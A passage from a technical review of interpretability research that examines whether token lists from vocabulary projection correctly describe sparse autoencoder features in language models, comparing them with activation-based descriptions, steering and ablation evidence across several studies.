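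The steering results still have two weaknesses as evidence about ordinary behaviour. They are chosen examples, with no count of how often clamping a random feature does what its label suggests. The researchers also usually had to clamp features to values outside their normal range to get interesting results, possibly because a concept normally involves several related features and they changed only one.

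At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over. There is a connection here with vocabulary projection. In most current transformers, each block normalises its input, so the block's output stays limited in size however large the clamped feature becomes. With a large enough clamp, the final residual stream is therefore almost parallel to $d_i$, and after the final normalisation the logits approach

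$$W_U \, \text{LN}(d_i)$$

which is the formula for the logit weights. A token list thus describes what such a model would predict if the feature drowned out everything else. Templeton and colleagues don't report which token the model repeated, so we can't tell whether it was at the top of the list. In normal use, many other features are active on the same token, and the later layers have much more influence on the result.

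### Effects that a fixed list can't show

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet affect the output in ways that depend on the rest of the text. One activates on the names of functions that add numbers. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies its inputs, asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2, and clamped this feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and described the function as returning the sum.

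The token "3" is correct only because 1 plus 2 is 3. If the inputs had been 4 and 5, a model that wrongly treated the function as addition would have output 9. A fixed token list can't contain the right answer to every sum, and words such as "sum" or "plus" would at best hint at what the feature does. The later layers have to combine the feature with the numbers.

Another feature activates on errors in code. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model printed an error message for correct code. The message began with "Traceback", a word that a token list might well contain. When they clamped the feature to a large negative value, the model responded to faulty code by printing the result the code would have produced without the bug, which again depends on the particular program.

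Factual recall works similarly. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the features that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" included ones for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers had the largest effects on "Boston", and the California feature had little.

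A token list for the Bryant feature could contain both "Sacramento" and "Boston", but this would be a strange way for the model to store the information. And if the feature is active on his name, it can affect the end of the sentence only through attention. Its most natural label, "Kobe Bryant", comes from the text that activates it.

Templeton and colleagues call the first Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked, because other comparison tokens brought up less obviously relevant features. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mainly concerned the output itself, and these features would be better candidates for naming by token list.

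### Attribution compared with projection

Ablation is slow, because it requires a separate run of the model for each active feature at each position. As a first step, Templeton and colleagues estimated the effects with attributions. For two possible next tokens A and B with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$f_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_h (z_A - z_B)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_h$ shows how the difference between the two logits would respond to a small change in the residual stream $h$ at the SAE's layer.

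This looks much like a logit weight, and the relation is easy to work out if we leave out the final normalisation and consider a single position. With the final residual stream again written as $h + u(h)$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $u$, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the two tokens' rows in $W_U$. The attribution is then

$$f_i\,(\ell_{i,A} - \ell_{i,B}) \;+\; f_i\,(w_A - w_B) \cdot J d_i$$

The part with the logit weights $\ell$ is the direct effect, and the part with $J$ estimates the response of the later layers.

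On two prompts, the first Bryant example and one about a character called John, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effects of ablation, compared with only 0.12 for activations. For the first Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the largest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active.

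The correlation of 0.81 supports calculating a feature's effects with the later layers included, not from its direction alone. The researchers did not report how well the logit weights alone would have done, which would be a useful comparison.

Templeton et al. don't project features onto the vocabulary anywhere in the paper or its appendices, but their discussion of limitations gives a reason for caution about reading weights in general. They were increasingly worried about interference weights, the accidental connections that Bricken et al. had seen in their plots, and this was one motive for using attributions to study how features interact. A large accidental weight for an unrelated token could put that token at the top of a token list, but it doesn't affect an attribution, which concerns two particular tokens in a particular text.

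The other limitations also affect how much one can trust a label. A feature could respond reliably to a concept but have no function, or its effects could differ from what its activations suggest. The researchers had seen no evidence of such a difference, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found examples, such as the feature for business competition and war.

The dictionaries are also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Nobody knows what the correct set of features would be, so we can't check an SAE or its labels against it.

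### Which work supports which claim

The table separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The Pythia column refers to Cunningham et al., the one-layer column to Bricken et al., and the last column to Templeton et al.

| Claim | Pythia models | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are readable from their activations | Supported in early layers, with little advantage over other methods in the last | Supported by blind ratings and by detailed checks of a few features | Supported for random features compared with neurons, and by ratings of four chosen features |
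| Features affect the output as expected | Supported for groups of features on one task, and for a few single features | Supported for a few features by ablation and steering | Supported for chosen features by steering, and on a few prompts by ablation |
| Token lists name features correctly | One feature, in the last layer | Supported for chosen features, with much noise in the lists | Not tested |

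Almost all the evidence for the last claim comes from places where no later layer can change a feature's effect. The best evidence that features in the middle of a large model do what their labels suggest comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, and those labels didn't come from token lists.

### How later papers use the three works

Whether this gap matters depends on what a paper cites the works for. It doesn't matter, for example, in *Latent Terms* (2026), where Clavié, Lee and colleagues cite all three as background for the idea that SAE features can correspond to patterns or concepts. They then use the 32,768 features of an SAE as search terms, so that a query finds documents that activate the same features. This can work even if nobody knows what any of the features mean, and they test it by measuring the quality of the search results.

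Zhang and colleagues also cite the three works when they introduce SAEs. They describe each decoder direction as "a distinct semantic direction" and say that the SAE gives researchers an actionable vocabulary. Here "vocabulary" is a metaphor for a set of features that one can find and adjust, not the model's tokens, but a reader could easily confuse it with the vocabulary in "vocabulary projection". Describing each direction as semantic also goes beyond the evidence, since some features have no clear meaning.

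A citation in such a passage can be quite loose. For example, the survey cites both works on multi-layer models, among others, for the statement that SAEs typically have 16 to 128 times as many features as the model has dimensions, but the factor was 2 in the main comparison by Cunningham and colleagues.

Arad and colleagues depend on token lists much more directly. They treat a feature's top 20 tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role", and count steering as successful when those tokens appear in the generated text. They don't cite the three SAE works for this use of tokens. They cite Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. for SAEs' promise in extracting interpretable features, and Huben et al. (2024) for choosing features by their activations. Huben et al. (2024) is the conference version of the Pythia paper by Cunningham et al. It has the same title but lists the authors in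 a different order, so the two versions can look like separate works.

Arad and colleagues present activations as an unreliable guide to steering, and token lists as part of the alternative. They rely on earlier uses of the logit lens, including Dar and colleagues on weights and Bloom and Lin on SAE features, for evidence that the lists are faithful. That literature shows that many directions have readable and informative lists, but it also includes counterexamples, such as the GPT-2 feature whose list suggests American states although the feature promotes words in capitals generally.

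Getting from an SAE to a name taken from a token list requires several assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **The feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern.** The three works give good reason to believe this of many features, though not of all.
- **Changing the feature changes the output in a related way.** They support this for chosen features, including some in the middle of a large model.
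- **Enough of the effect takes the direct path to the logits.** This is almost automatic in a one-layer model or a last layer. Elsewhere it needs separate evidence, such as the ablations by Liu and Deng, which found that features with coherent lists usually do affect their top token.
- **The top tokens reflect that effect and not interference.** Bricken et al. found both kinds of weight in the same lists, so one has to check.
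- **The tokens suggest the right concept to a reader.** The apostrophe feature shows how this can fail even when the effect on the output is exactly as expected.

The three works are enough to support the claims about patterns in text and, if cited with some care, the claim that features can influence the output. The remaining assumptions need evidence from the specific model and layer being studied.

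### The case for using token lists anyway

Token lists have a reasonable justification even if none of these papers tested them. When Cunningham and colleagues traced the closing-bracket feature back through Pythia-70M, they found that features with similar meanings in different layers often point in similar directions. If a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer, we can use the unembedding matrix to interpret it before the last layer too. The projection leaves out what the later layers add, but it should often indicate the right topic.

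The steering results are consistent with this. If clamping a bridge feature makes a model write about bridges, the tokens that the feature directly promotes may well include words about bridges. They might not, because the later layers could produce all of those words, but this is a sensible first guess for features with a concrete subject. It is a much less promising guess for a feature like the one for addition, whose effect depends on the other words in the text.

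Token lists are also most accurate in the last layers, where activating texts may be least helpful. The Pythia results suggest that explanations based on these texts lose much of their advantage there, and the missing information may be what the feature promotes. Arad and colleagues use SAEs for steering, where the effect on the output matters, and a token list is at least meant to describe that effect.

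Ablation also takes more computation than projection. If 300 features are active on each of 20 tokens in a prompt, ablating every one separately would take 6,000 runs of the model, and the results would apply only to that prompt. Projection doesn't require these runs, and a researcher can then use ablation or steering on the few features that look relevant.

Arad and colleagues do something close to this. Although they state in general terms that the lists are faithful, they test this assumption for each feature by measuring whether forcing the feature to be active makes its listed tokens more likely. They find that even a very low threshold on this measure excludes about 60% of features.

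## How accurate are descriptions taken from the vocabulary?

Arad and colleagues use their threshold to test whether a feature promotes the tokens on its list. A description written from that list could still be wrong, or less accurate than one written from the texts that activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the main comparison of the two kinds of description, scoring both on several thousand features.

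The activation-based descriptions, called MaxAct, were mostly the labels already on Neuronpedia. For VocabProj, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from token lists. TokenChange finds the tokens by steering. It runs the model on 32 short passages, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. GPT-4o mini then describes the feature from the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. TokenChange therefore measures the feature's total effect on the logits, while VocabProj covers only the direct effect. All three methods were also combined, either in one prompt or by joining the finished descriptions.

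The SAE features came from the residual stream and the MLPs of Gemma-2 2B (4,160 features), Llama-3.1 8B (2,560) and GPT-2 small (2,880), with 40 from each layer of each SAE. Each SAE had between 16,000 and 128,000 features in total. The comparison also covered 2,560 ordinary neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

### Two tests of a description

The input test measures whether a description predicts when the feature activates. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five.

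The output test measures whether the description predicts what steering does. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four different values, which gives 12 short texts. Repeating this with two randomly chosen features gives two more sets of texts. GPT-4o mini then sees the description and all three sets, and has to pick the set that came from the described feature. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

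Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the clamping values so that each changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount, because stronger steering produced degenerate text. Two of the four values are negative, so half of the texts come from giving the feature a negative activation. SAE features never have negative activations in normal use, so these texts probably make the test noisier.

A feature from an MLP in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B shows why the tests can rank descriptions differently. According to the blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, it activates most on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "weekend", "day" and "year". The feature seems to help complete phrases like "election year". Its activation-based description is about political events, which should help with the input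 test but not with recognising text about weekends. The description from its token list is about units of time, which should help with the output test but not with finding sentences that activate the feature.

### The scores

Each cell gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The 95% confidence intervals extend one to three percentage points either way.

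| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, one prompt | All three, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 57 / 49 | 50 / 57 | 45 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 58 / 67 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50 / 35 | 21 / 37 | 22 / 40 | 56 / 49 | 32 / 50 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 30 / 72 | 18 / 64 | 21 / 72 | 36 / 71 | 29 / 75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56 / 50 | 20 / 48 | 25 / 53 | 63 / 52 | 39 / 56 |
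| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44 / 44 | 24 / 43 | 25 / 43 | 60 / 47 | 42 / 47 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 40 / 34 | 6 / 38 | 6 / 37 | 50 / 37 | 24 / 37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86 / 37 | 71 / 46 | 74 / 44 | 86 / 42 | 85 / 45 |

On the input test, MaxAct beats VocabProj by 6 to 36 points in every row. This is expected, since MaxAct descriptions come from activating texts.

The paper says that the reverse holds on the output test across all models and feature types, but the scores for VocabProj don't support this. Among the six groups of SAE features, its token lists clearly predicted the effects of steering better than MaxAct's descriptions in only one, Gemma's residual stream. They did clearly worse for Llama's residual stream, and the confidence intervals overlap for the other four. VocabProj was also clearly ahead for the neurons.

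The output scores also overstate how often the judge recognised the right set, because a guess is right a third of the time. If the judge either recognises the set or guesses, a score of 57% means it recognised the set for about 35% of features, and 49% means about 24%. For Gemma's MLP features, VocabProj's 37% means about 6%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer, but the joined descriptions reached 50% on the same features, so the steered texts did contain usable information.

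The input scores for neurons aren't comparable with those for SAE features. An SAE feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, and a tie at zero counts as a failure. A neuron almost always has some activation, so even a random description would pass about half the time.

Comparing VocabProj with TokenChange gives a rough idea of how much a description loses by ignoring later layers. The difference on the output test is small for most groups of features and clear only for Llama's residual stream, where TokenChange scores 8 points higher.

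Human ratings were similar overall. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, and preferred MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and the combined prompt for both. VocabProj's advantage was smaller than expected, perhaps because people struggle to spot subtle changes across many texts. In a separate check on 100 features, the judge model matched descriptions to steered texts better than human annotators did.

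### What combining the sources adds

For Gemma's residual stream, the best combinations are about 10 points better than any single method on each test. The token list doesn't account for all of this gain. Adding it to the activating texts in one prompt raised the input score from 57% to 67%, but the output score was 52%, lower than for the token list alone, possibly because the labelling model relied mainly on the texts. Adding the TokenChange tokens to the texts instead gave an input score of 67% and an output score of 62%.

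The gains on the input test may not come entirely from the token list. VocabProj descriptions pass this test for only 6% of GPT-2's MLP features, yet adding the token list to the texts raised the score from 40% to 51%. A list that does poorly alone can still help when combined with the texts, but the combined prompt is also worded differently, which could account for some of the gain. Running that prompt with the texts alone would separate the two effects.

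Joined descriptions do best on the output test for most SAE features but often do worse than MaxAct on the input test. This may be because they mention several topics, only one of which activates the feature. A model that writes sentences from the whole description would then write some that don't activate it. The output test would be easier because the judge needs to find only one matching topic.

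Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the two descriptions covered different but compatible aspects, such as events and units of time, and in another 23% the token list suggested a broader concept. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. For one of these features, the MaxAct description was about notable locations, organisations or events, while the VocabProj description was about self-reflection and purpose.

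### Waking up dead features

A token list may be the only evidence of what a dead feature represents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 2B features that Neuronpedia classed as dead and used such lists to look for inputs that would activate them. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences that Gemini wrote from the VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, and about 1,450 random combinations of the listed tokens.

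They managed to activate 491 residual-stream features (62%, by the paper's count) and 85 MLP features (9%). In 423 of these 576 cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough, while the others needed more context. For example, the token list of one feature in layer 23 suggested video games, and a line about player agency and branching narratives activated it. When they steered with this feature, the model wrote about games.

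This is a good use of token lists but weaker evidence that the lists are accurate. Each feature had about 1,600 chances to activate, and any activation counted as success. The paper doesn't report how often tokens from another feature's list would have activated it. Some of the features may also have been rarely active rather than dead, since the sample Neuronpedia uses, 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, contains only 3.2 million tokens.

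### Why they dropped the encoder and the embedding matrix

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose to pair the decoder direction with the unembedding matrix after a pilot study on the input test. This pair scored 44% on Gemma, 27% on Llama and 29% on GPT-2, compared with 29%, 16% and 21% for the encoder direction with the embedding matrix.

The pilot had only 140 features, and the confidence intervals for the two pairs overlap in all three models. Gemma's embeddings are tied, so projecting the decoder direction through the embedding or unembedding matrix should give nearly the same list, apart from any difference in normalisation. Yet the two versions scored 44% and 52%. If the scores of nearly identical lists can differ by 8 points, a 15-point difference isn't strong evidence against the encoder.

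Averaging over layers could also hide cases where the encoder is useful. Liu and Deng found that in Llama-3.1-8B the encoder's lists are often coherent in the first layers but almost never after the first third of the model.

### What each method costs

Finding activating texts requires running the model on a large sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that this takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations for all the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 2B with the sample Neuronpedia uses. Vocabulary projection takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, about 140 times fewer. With a sample the size of the Pile, the difference would be seven or eight orders of magnitude.

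They give an even lower figure for TokenChange, $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations, which looks like a mistake. The model has to process the 32 passages of 32 tokens again for every feature it clamps. If each token takes as many operations as the MaxAct estimate implies, $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations would cover about eight features. At the same rate, TokenChange needs more computation than MaxAct beyond about 3,100 features, because MaxAct finds activating texts for every feature in a single pass over the sample.

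These estimates seem to leave out the labelling model, which has to write a description for each feature whatever evidence it is given. The saving from vocabulary projection is therefore smaller than estimated, unless a researcher reads the token lists directly.

### Models trained to explain directions

*SAEVerbalizer* adds a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream of a Gemma 3 model while the model processes a fixed instruction to state the concept. The layers after the insertion point, fine-tuned on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, then generate the explanation. Training the largest version took about two hours on four A100 processors.

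Unlike vocabulary projection, this method lets later layers process the direction before the model chooses any words. However, the training labels come from texts that activate the feature, so the model learns mainly to describe when a feature activates.

A judge found that 56% of the explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's label in the best configuration, at layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 1% before fine-tuning. With less training data, agreement was 49% at layer 16 and 20% at layer 53, possibly because fewer layers remained after layer 53 to process the direction. Token lists are most accurate in late layers, so the two methods might complement each other.

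*SAEVerbalizer* reports no comparison with token lists. Its only comparison with activation-based methods is agreement with their labels, which doesn't show that either explanation is right. The test features were limited to those whose labels passed a model-based filter. When the researchers inspected 200 random features by hand, they found no coherent pattern in the activating texts for 155, and Neuronpedia's label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45.

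He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a similar model but also rewarded explanations according to the texts written from them. The model writes six candidate explanations for a feature, a second language model writes four texts from each, and training favours the candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly. They evaluated the model with both of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests and a stricter one, which measures how many of ten sentences written from a description activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. The table shows the scores for 300 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

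| Source of the description | Input test | Output test | Sentences with strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default labels | 63% | 63% | 21% |
| Neuronpedia, labels by GPT-5 | 77% | 63% | 39% |
| Trained explainer | 77% | 71% | 46% |

Replacing the default GPT-4o mini labels with GPT-5 labels added 14 points on the input test and almost nothing on the output test. A model that interprets activating texts better therefore doesn't necessarily produce better descriptions of a feature's effect. The trained explainer did better on the output test, although its rewards were based only on activations. The extra information may have come from the decoder direction, which the explainer had access to.

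Rewarding activation too strongly seems to lower the output score. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates from two to ten, more sentences activated the feature strongly, but the output score fell. They suggest that the explanations became too narrow. This is another reason not to judge a description by activations alone.

They didn't include vocabulary projection as a baseline either, so the scores from 2025 are still the main evidence on how it compares with other methods.

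### How a vague description can score well

The default labels in the last table pass the input test for 63% of features, although only 21% of the sentences written from them activate the feature strongly. The test is lenient because it compares two averages, so one weakly active sentence out of five can be enough to pass. For example, if a feature responds only to the programming language Dart, the label "programming" would pass if one of the five sentences mentioned Dart and the neutral sentences were about cooking.

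The output test is lenient in a different way, because the alternatives are random features. Suppose a description fits the steered texts of a share $s$ of all features as well as it fits those of the right one, and the judge picks at random among the sets that fit. The chance of passing is then

$$(1-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2s(1-s) + \tfrac{1}{3}s^2 = 1 - s + \tfrac{1}{3}s^2$$

A description that fits one feature in ten would pass 90% of the time, even though it would fit 1,600 features in an SAE with 16,000. Bricken and colleagues' 74% test has the same weakness because its alternatives were random tokens.

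The side-by-side reading of 100 features also suggests that passing both tests isn't a high standard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues included only descriptions that had passed both, but in 13% of the pairs the two descriptions had no clear relation to each other. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* is also lenient, because it counts an explanation as agreeing with the label if one is a broader version of the other.

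McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that human experts had labelled, and 101 of the features shared the label "plural nouns". On average, a label left about as much uncertainty about which feature it described as a choice among seven features. The collection contains many features for grammatical number, so labels may repeat less often in a random sample.

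Features in different layers may represent the same thing, so some repetition of labels is harmless. But common scoring methods don't show which repeated labels are harmless. In detection scoring, for example, a judge reads a label and a text and predicts whether the feature is active on that text. The score depends only on the label and that feature's activations, so it doesn't fall if the label fits many other features equally well.

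Labels that describe a feature's output also repeat. In the same collection, 25 features have the label "promotes singular verbs" and 18 have "promotes plural verbs". Features that share a label may well have token lists that differ in which verbs come first and by how much, but the three-word label omits this.

McCann proposes testing each label against the features most similar to the one it describes. A judge model would see one text that activates only the labelled feature and another that activates only its neighbour, then say which fits the label better. A label such as "plural nouns" would score about 50% if it were equally true of both features. McCann hasn't yet run this test with a judge model. A similar change to the output test would replace its two random features with the two whose token lists are most like the target's.

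## Which features and layers does the projection miss?

A description written from a token list can't be more informative than the list, and for many features the promoted tokens have nothing obvious in common. Liu and Deng provide the most detailed measurements of how often this happens. They projected SAE features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the token lists automatically instead of reading them.

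### Measuring whether a list is coherent

Liu and Deng tried 23 measures and kept three that overlap only moderately: spelling similarity, embedding similarity and entropy. They call a feature "semantic" if it passes a threshold on all three.

Spelling similarity uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one token into another. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer token and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Changing "freezer" into "freezing" takes three edits, so their similarity is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63. A feature's score is the average similarity over all 45 pairs of its top ten tokens.

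By this measure, "ice" and "cold" have a similarity of 0. Embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It can still show that the two words are related if the model gives them similar vectors.

Entropy measures whether a feature concentrates on a few tokens. A softmax over the 100 highest logit weights turns them into shares $p_k$, and the entropy is

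$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln 100, about 4.605, if all 100 tokens have equal weight. The number $e^H$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

Requiring all three makes "semantic" a narrow label. A feature that promotes the names of planets could fail on spelling. Partition features, which sort the vocabulary into large groups, would probably fail on entropy. The GPT-2 feature for verbs ending in "-ing" promotes tokens that are easy to describe, but the verbs mean different things and may not have similar embeddings. The projection can therefore be useful for understanding a feature that doesn't meet all three criteria.

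### What a quarter of the features means

None of the three scores has a natural gap between coherent and incoherent lists. Liu and Deng therefore set each threshold at the median for one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied the same thresholds to the other layers. Using the median means that half the features at that layer pass each test. An eighth would pass all three if the tests were unrelated, and half would if the tests always agreed.

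With these thresholds, an average of 24% of features per layer pass in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama. Stricter or looser thresholds change the shares a great deal:

| Thresholds set at | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| Median | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th percentile (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

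So the shares don't show that the projection works for a quarter of features and fails for the rest. They also can't be compared between models, because each model has its own thresholds. The entropy limit is 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, equivalent to 1.7 equally weighted tokens, and 2.91 in Llama, equivalent to 18. A feature spread evenly over 15 tokens would pass in Llama, but one spread over just two would fail in Gemma.

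The pattern over depth is much more stable. At every threshold in the table, the ranking of layers by their share of semantic features correlated at 0.95 or higher with the ranking at the median.

### Early layers and tied embeddings

In both Gemma models, the share of features that pass is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to more than 50% at the last layer.

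The rise towards the end is expected, since fewer layers remain between the feature and the output. The high share at the start of Gemma is more surprising, because nearly the whole model lies between those features and the unembedding.

Tied embeddings may explain why an early feature that detects " cat" has " cat" and its variants at the top of its token list. The residual stream starts out as the embedding of the current token, so the feature's encoder direction should be close to the embedding of " cat". In Gemma's SAEs, a feature's decoder direction usually resembles its encoder direction, though less so in the early layers. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so the embedding of " cat" is also its vector in $W_U$, and a decoder direction close to that vector gives " cat" a high score.

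In a tied model, a coherent token list for an early feature may show which token the feature has read rather than which token the model will predict next. A feature that reads " cat", for example, adds directly to the logit of " cat", but words seldom follow themselves, so later layers will often have to cancel this contribution. It is therefore safer to treat the list as a clue about the feature's input until steering or ablation shows that it also predicts the output.

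Llama has separate input embedding and unembedding matrices, so a feature that detects " cat" needn't have a decoder direction that matches " cat" in $W_U$. The tokens from its decoder projection can be meaningless even though the feature has a simple interpretation. Projecting the encoder direction onto the input embeddings recovers many of these features. With this encoder projection, the share of features that pass is very high in Llama's first layers, then falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the model. In Gemma, the encoder projection gives almost the same U shape as the decoder projection, with averages of about 25%.

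Around layer 11 of Llama's 32 layers, fewer than 1% of features pass with either projection. Averaged over all layers, only 8.9% pass with the encoder projection, so a researcher who used both projections would still have no coherent list of tokens for most features.

The entropy test is also a weak check on encoder lists. Liu and Deng don't normalise the encoder direction, so the scores are small and the softmax is almost flat. The entropy limits for the three models lie between 4.598 and 4.605, practically the maximum. A feature can pass with its weight spread almost evenly over 100 tokens, so whether a list counts as coherent depends mainly on spelling and embedding similarity.

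Tied embeddings may not be the cause of the difference between the models. Llama is the only untied model in the comparison, but its SAEs also have twice as many features as those of Gemma-2-9B, and their encoder and decoder directions are less alike. The Qwen3 family would allow a closer comparison, because only its smaller models have tied embeddings.

### Do the coherent lists mean anything?

Liu and Deng checked their automatic scores against a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. At eight layers for each model and projection, they gave it the top five tokens of 1,000 features that passed and 1,000 that failed, and had it classify whether each feature's tokens had one coherent meaning. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the two groups were equal in size, this means the scores and Llama agreed on about 91% of features.

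Every failing feature in this check had failed all three tests, so the check included no borderline cases, such as a list of planets that fails only on spelling. Agreement over all features would probably be lower. Even among these failing features, the judge found a coherent meaning in about 14% of the decoder lists from Gemma-2-9B.

In ablation experiments on Llama and Gemma-2-9B, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Llama, the median change was between 1.2 and 4.6, compared with about 0.1 for the comparison features. The Llama layers tested were all in the second half of the model, so these results don't cover the early layers, where Llama's decoder lists are rarely coherent.

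The change in the whole next-token distribution is a fairer measure, because there was no particular reason to expect the comparison features to affect those tokens. Liu and Deng report this change as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The median was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and at most about 0.005 for the comparison features.

However, the semantic features may have been more active than the comparison features. Ablating a feature removes its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions to within 5%, but not the activations. They tested each semantic feature at its peak, on the text that activates it most, while the comparison feature only had to be active at the same position. If the activations were 60 and 3, the first ablation would remove about 20 times as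 much. The experiment is good evidence that semantic features affect their top tokens, but it doesn't show that an equally active feature with an incoherent token list would affect the output less.

### Features that direct attention

A feature with a meaningless token list may still have a clear function inside the model. For example, it may help determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws information from.

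An attention head computes a query and a key at every position by multiplying the normalised residual stream by the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more strongly the head attends from the first to the second. When feature $i$ is active, it adds $W_Q d_i$ to the query and $W_K d_i$ to the key, up to scaling. The feature's logit weights are computed with the unembedding instead of these matrices, so a feature can change which positions a head attends to even if its logit weights are small or look random.

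Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each feature, acting as a query, would attend to every other feature acting as a key in the next layer:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Here $d_{head}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and each decoder direction is normalised first. A softmax over all $j$ turns the scores into shares of attention. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to only ten features. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

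| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

These percentages are hard to apply to ordinary text. The calculation makes it harder for features to qualify because each one competes for attention with the whole dictionary, whereas a real head distributes attention over the tokens in the text, each with many active features. On the other hand, normalising a single decoder direction scales it up to the size of an entire residual stream, which makes the attention more concentrated. The percentages also depend on the thresholds. If query specialists only had to place 25% of their attention on ten features, the share in Gemma-2-9B would rise to 80%.

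Ablations support this idea. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. The same was true for key hubs in 88% to 98% of pairs, although the change in attention from later tokens was typically only around 0.001. These experiments again matched the features by the length of their decoder directions but not by their activations.

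The pattern across Gemma-2's layers is further evidence that the calculation reflects something real about the model. The number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama doesn't have this alternating design, and its number of specialists doesn't alternate.

A feature with a coherent token list may still help direct attention. In Gemma, features with incoherent lists tend to have higher attention scores than those with coherent lists, especially among the highest scorers, but the two groups overlap a great deal. In Llama's early layers the relation can reverse, with features that recognise particular input tokens scoring higher.

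In Llama, 21% of features have coherent decoder lists, 9% have coherent encoder lists, 10% are query specialists and 1% are key hubs. These groups may overlap, so about 60% or more of features belong to none of them.

Some of the others may have effects that Liu and Deng didn't measure. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, but a feature can also supply the information the head copies, or change what the next MLP does. It may also go unused in the next layer and affect only a later one. Larger dictionaries can also hide a role by splitting it between several features that each fall below the threshold.

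### Correcting for the later layers

If a feature affects the output through later layers, the obvious fix is to estimate the effect of those layers and then apply the unembedding. This may be necessary even for reading whole residual streams. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

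The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, so that

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

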